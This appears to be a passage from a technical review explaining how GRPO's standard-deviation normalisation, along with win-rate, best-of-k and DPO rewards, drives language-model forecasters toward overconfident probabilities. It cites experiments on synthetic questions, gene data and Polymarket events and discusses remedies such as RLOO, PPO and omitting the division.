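The constant ε weakens the effect only if it is large compared with the standard deviation of the scores. The denominator is then nearly the same for both outcomes, so division barely changes the relative sizes of the advantages. For example, if ε were 0.1 and the reports for an event with a probability of 0.7 had a standard deviation of 0.01, training would stop raising the reports at about 0.72. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001. When a model reports whole percentages, different reports nearly always produce scores much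 further apart than that, so ε makes practically no difference. If all the answers are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This derivation gives the average direction of an update, not the speed or final result of training. Each event happens only once, and the model cannot observe its probability. It can learn how often events happen among questions it treats as similar, and that frequency serves as p.

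### Experiments with known probabilities and with genes

Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. The first was GRPO with the division removed. The second, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another model to predict the score and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The third, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average score of the other answers, so its advantage is exactly the relative score. All four used the logarithmic score as the reward.

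In the first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. They chose each category's true probability at random between 0 and 1 and used it to draw the outcomes. In place of a language model, they used a simple table that gave a reported probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category.

GRPO with division drove the reports to 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. The other three methods learned nearly correct probabilities. The expected calibration error was 0.239 with division and 0.002 without it.

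The size of the error fits the theory. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75. A model that outputs 0.99 for all of them overestimates them by 0.24 on average.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on results from a large laboratory study in which researchers reduced the activity of individual genes in human cells and measured how other genes responded. The model had to give the probability that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec then tested the model on genes whose reduction was not in the training data.

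| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the answer the model rated more likely was correct. It hardly changed, because exaggerating a probability from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change which answer the model rates more likely. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

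AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher report than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Division lowered it slightly on the gene questions and from 0.82 to 0.75 on the artificial ones. Once the model reports nearly the same extreme probability for events with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, adjusting its reports afterwards can't recover the difference.

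Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether clipping caused the overconfidence. Training programs often make several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates can change the probability of each word. On the artificial questions, they tried one update per batch without clipping, ten with a loose limit, and ten with a very strict limit. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 in all three cases, so clipping did not cause its overconfidence on these questions. The other methods' error never exceeded 0.008.

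The gene experiment is less conclusive about how large the harm would be in practice. Bereket and Leskovec used one small model and made half of the examples strong effects, although such effects are naturally rare. To see where training would lead, they evaluated GRPO at the same late stage as the other methods, even though its score on held-out validation data had begun to fall early on. A developer who stopped GRPO at its best validation score would probably have had a less overconfident model.

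The experiment's use of only four answers per group is also a minor limitation. The general formula assumes large groups, but the derivation for answers that are close together works for any group of two or more. More importantly, Bereket and Leskovec did not train a model with the Brier score. They only calculated the advantages it would produce, which showed a similar bias.

### A larger model and a second reward

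Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The training set had 1,028 events with two or more possible outcomes, each forecast on at least three dates. The model produced 16 answers for each event and date. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without division, and kept the other settings the same within each pair.

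The table shows results on 230 later events at the last stage compared. The Brier loss here sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. For the logarithmic score, higher is better.

| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Invalid answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
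| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Division made both scores worse under both rewards, and the harm grew as training continued. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731, and giving every option the same probability would have produced 0.771. Training with division raised the loss above that of the untrained model, and with the logarithmic reward it ended slightly above 0.771.

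Part of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score. Without them, the gap in Brier loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.04. Under the logarithmic reward, both models gave few invalid answers and the gap remains about 0.09. When Ye and colleagues compared each pair of models only on forecasts that were valid for both, the benefit of removing the division was still statistically significant.

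The difference in how often the model's favourite outcome occurred was not significant. Ye and colleagues split the Brier loss into its components and found that division had mainly increased miscalibration, and that the reported probabilities had become too extreme. The gene experiment showed the same pattern, but this model is much larger and gathers its own evidence.

The proof does not cover the whole training process. It assumes that all the answers in a group rely on the same evidence, but each answer involved its own searches. It also leaves out the reward's penalties for badly formatted answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof that division harms such a system. The experiment's confidence intervals account for the choice of test events but not for differences between repeated training runs, although the same effect appeared under two rewards, which makes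 luck a less likely explanation.

### Where division does little harm

The distortion occurs only when outcomes are uncertain. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the same response always earns the same reward. In that case, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each problem counts in training, but not which responses to it earn above-average rewards.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that removing the division had little effect on accuracy when a model of about one billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%. A variant without the division, which also dropped an adjustment for answer length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. The forecasting experiments also found little effect on accuracy.

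Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also do harm when the rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as an answer's true quality plus a random error. If several answers are almost equally good, most of the variation in their rewards is error, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. In the paper's experiments with rewards from a model that judges writing, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. When rewards were sparse and free of noise, the division had little effect.

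Random errors that differ from answer to answer favour no particular kind of answer in the long run. In forecasting, however, all the answers are scored against the same outcome, and the division favours exaggerated answers even on average.

*GDPO* (2026) concludes that removing the division can also make training with several rewards unstable. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With division, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format, averaged over five runs. Without it, none did, although the accuracy of the calls was nearly the same. But Ye and colleagues, who also rewarded correct formatting, had very few invalid answers without division.

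### How far the comparison with a contest goes

With two answers, GRPO is a winner-take-all contest, apart from the negligible effect of ε. With three or more different reports, the margins between scores matter too. In the first table of this section, the honest report of 0.7 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so it could never win a contest for the top score. GRPO still gives it a positive average advantage of 0.22, because it scores better than the group's average whether or not the event happens. The exaggerated report of 0.9 gets a larger average advantage.

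A large contest also gives some entrants a reason to bet against their beliefs, but GRPO does not. In the earlier example, ten people all believe an event has a probability of 0.8. Eight report 1, two report 0, and nobody can gain by switching. Suppose a model gives the same ten reports. With division by the group's standard deviation, each report of 1 gets +0.5 if the event happens and −0.5 if it does not, while each report of 0 gets −2 if it happens and +2 if it does not. The averages are +0.3 for a report of 1 and −1.2 for a report of 0, so training makes the reports of 0 rarer until almost every answer is 1. The ten contest reports averaged 0.8, which matched the entrants' belief, but averaging many answers from the trained model would give a number close to 1.

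A human contestant exaggerates in order to win, but GRPO can make a model's answers more exaggerated without any such strategy. The same model generates every answer in a group, each without access to the others, and exaggerated answers become more common because the update reinforces them.

Finally, adding questions reduces the distortion in a contest but not in GRPO. A contest organiser adds up the scores before choosing a winner, so if an entrant exaggerates on every question, the large losses count as well as the small gains. GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each question before the results are added up, so each of 10,000 training questions has the same distortion as a one-question contest.

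## Other competitive training signals and how to avoid the distortion

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, GRPO keeps honest reports optimal under a proper score, but only if each answer's reward depends only on its own report and the outcome. Some developers instead reward answers for beating the rest of their group or for differing from it. These rewards are competitive before GRPO processes them, so omitting the division doesn't remove the competition.

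### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Gao and colleagues analyse such rewards under GRPO without division. For a group of G answers, they prove that the average update favours answers with a high value of

own expected reward − (1/(G − 1)) × total expected reward of the other answers

The second term arises because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. An answer that raises the others' rewards also raises that average, so GRPO penalises that answer. To maximise the group's total reward, a developer would need to give the second term a weight of +1.

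Under an ordinary proper score, the second term doesn't discourage honest reports. As with the relative score, one answer's report can't change the others' rewards, so the term is the same for every possible report.

The second term does matter when a developer adds a bonus for variety to the reward. Suppose a model gives two answers, and both get a bonus if they differ. The bonus raises both rewards equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. With more answers, GRPO still gives this kind of bonus less than half its proper weight, for example a third with four answers and three sevenths with eight.

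Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. They asked a model with nine billion parameters to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The aim was for the model's answers, over many samples, to have the same distribution as the population's. The reward was

2 × share of the population giving that answer − share of the other answers that match it

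Suppose 60% of a population chooses A and 40% chooses B. If the model's two answers are both A, each earns 0.2. If they differ, A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8, so the group's total reward is much higher. But GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it gives two A answers an advantage of zero and favours A when the answers differ. The model therefore learns to answer A every time.

The experiment had the same result. Gao and colleagues measured the squared error between the model's distribution and the population's on new questions. With two answers per question, GRPO raised this error from 0.20 to 0.49, and on 97% of test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were identical. Team-GRPO, a corrected method that credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward, lowered the error to 0.08. With four or eight answers, GRPO's error was about 0.18, still more than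 twice Team-GRPO's.

With two answers, GRPO's error was 0.51, and dividing by the standard deviation made little difference to that result. The competition came from the reward and the subtraction. The experiment involved matching known distributions of opinion, not forecasting events, so it is not evidence that GRPO without division distorts an ordinary proper score.

### Win rates, ranks and the best of several answers

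A within-group win rate is the share of the other answers that an answer beats. It favours exaggeration even without division, as do the contest points described earlier, which are awarded for each rival beaten. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average win rates of those reports are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Awarding points for each place in the group has the same effect.

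Subtracting the average makes a win-rate reward G/(G − 1) times as strong, because an answer that beats another also lowers the other's win rate. Gao and colleagues call this "harmless alone", since it changes the size of the update but not its direction. It matters when a developer adds a win-rate bonus to a proper score, because only the bonus becomes stronger. With two answers (G = 2), subtracting the average doubles the bonus. In the earlier game, where a forecaster believed the probability was 0.8 and put a quarter of the weight on winning, the best report was 0.9. Doubling the winning term raises the best report to 1.

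Team-GRPO would not make a win-rate reward useful for forecasting. The win rates in a group always add up to the same total, so no change in the model's reports can improve it, and the average update is zero.

Best-of-k rewards score a group of k answers by its best one. They suit problems where a checker can pick out the correct solution, but nobody can pick out the best forecast before the event. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model gives four answers. If all four report 0.7, the best quadratic score in the group averages 0.79. If the model instead reports 1 in 57% of its answers and 0 in the rest, the best of four averages 0.94, although a single answer averages only 0.53. If every answer receives the group's best score as its reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. A method that optimised this reward correctly would train the model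 to guess extreme forecasts instead of reporting 0.7.

There seems to be no published test of within-group win rates, rank points or best-of-k rewards on probability reports, so these conclusions rest on calculation alone. But researchers have trained forecasters on ranked pairs. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. On a web page with the same title, Turtel and colleagues describe how to apply DPO to forecasts. The model makes two forecasts for a question, the developers rank them by distance from the outcome, and DPO makes the closer one more likely relative to the other.

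Each comparison in direct preference optimization (DPO) is a one-question contest between two forecasts. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a report of 0.9 beats an honest report of 0.7 70% of the time. DPO has a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and Turtel and colleagues set it to 0.1. Under the standard DPO formula, a model that fitted these preferences exactly would multiply its odds of choosing 0.9 over 0.7 by (7/3)¹⁰, or almost 5,000.

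In their comparison, the DPO model was less accurate and less well calibrated than the best alternative. This result is consistent with the calculation but doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because DPO training also used four passes through the data while the other methods used one. Training on ranked pairs can still help, and according to the web page, it improved two models' accuracy.

Developers can introduce the same distortion when they choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Suppose 100 events each have a probability of 0.7, and one checkpoint reports 0.7 for every event while another reports 0.8. The overconfident checkpoint gets the better score on about 70 of them, so a developer who counts wins will almost certainly choose it. Comparing total scores instead would select the accurate checkpoint about 89% of the time. These figures are also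 calculated, and there seems to be no experiment comparing the two methods for choosing a forecasting checkpoint.

### Training without the division

A developer using an ordinary proper score can avoid the distortion by omitting the division. RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers, and PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the score, also produced well-calibrated models in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. None of these methods would fix a win-rate reward, which favours exaggeration whatever the developer subtracts.

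Turtel and colleagues tested some of these choices on real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, using the Brier loss as a penalty, and gave it news headlines from before each forecast date. With standard GRPO and no additional safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme.

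Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares alone don't prove that one model is better calibrated. But the model trained with division also gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

The next table shows results on 1,265 later questions, where lower numbers are better. Turtel and colleagues trained the models in the second and third rows on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. ReMax is the method that subtracts a learned estimate, and its results are for seven combined forecasts per question.

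| Forecaster | Brier loss | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, though neither was as accurate as the market. The table doesn't show whether a learned estimate works better than omitting the division, because the differences between the two are small and ReMax had the benefit of combined forecasts and a higher learning rate.

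The results also don't show how much of the improvement requires reinforcement learning. A developer could instead adjust the original model's probabilities with a formula fitted to past questions. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommend comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and amount of compute.

More recent forecasters also omit the division. Ye and colleagues' best model had a Brier loss of 0.626, down from 0.731 before training, on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. Some of the gain came from training on several forecast dates per event, since a version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668. The best model still trailed the market's forecasts by 0.40 points on the logarithmic score, compared with 0.73 before training.

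Ye and colleagues report that OpenForecaster, a method that trains models on questions generated from news, also omits the division. This preserves the incentive to report honestly, but a model can still forecast badly if it knows too little. When they applied the method to the same starting model, the Brier loss improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. They suggest that the trained model did poorly because it gathered less evidence, making 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

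### Why developers keep the division

The main reason to divide is to keep the size of updates stable from one question to the next. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division also strengthens the signal from rare successes. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, give the advantage of a correct answer as

√((1 − r)/r)

where r is the share of answers in the group that are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6. If four are correct, each gets an advantage of 1. Without division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5, so a rare success on a hard problem would stand out less.

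Division doesn't remove every imbalance between easy and hard questions. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO gives correct answers to hard problems too little credit on average, with or without division.

In forecasting, there is less reason to equalise the questions. If a model's reports differ only slightly, choosing the best one hardly improves the expected score, so the update should be small.

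Turtel and colleagues found, however, that omitting the division made training more sensitive to outliers, and that some answers mixed Chinese with English or broke down into nonsense. They added penalties for unexplained answers, nonsense and text in the wrong language. With these safeguards and the larger training set, nonsense became rarer and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

The Brier loss limits the instability because it can't exceed 1 on a yes-or-no question. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 on the actual outcome as 0.001. They point out that this makes the score slightly improper. A forecaster who is 99.95% sure gets a better expected score by reporting 100%, because the penalty for being wrong is the same either way.

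A developer who wants to control the scale of updates can divide by the spread of scores over a whole batch of questions. Suppose a batch contains 64 independent events, each with a probability of 0.7, and the model reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on every one. In the earlier example, dividing by each group's standard deviation moved the best report to about 0.84. Dividing by the batch's spread moves it only to about 0.703, because one outcome hardly affects that spread. However, if all 64 events depended on the same election result, the best report would again be 0.84. Dividing by a fixed number would avoid the problem completely. There seems to be no published test of batch normalization on probability reports.

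Other ways to balance questions can also distort forecasts. Zhou and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, adjust the weight of each maths problem according to its difficulty, which they estimate from the rewards. In forecasting, low rewards may just mean that the outcome was surprising. If surprising outcomes counted double, someone who believed 0.7 would do best to report about 0.54. A safer weight would depend only on information available before the outcome is known, such as the spread of the probabilities in the other answers.

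A developer could also score reports against a market price instead of the outcome. Once the price is fixed, each report has only one possible score, so dividing by the group's standard deviation can't favour one outcome over the other. But the model would learn to imitate the market, including its mistakes.
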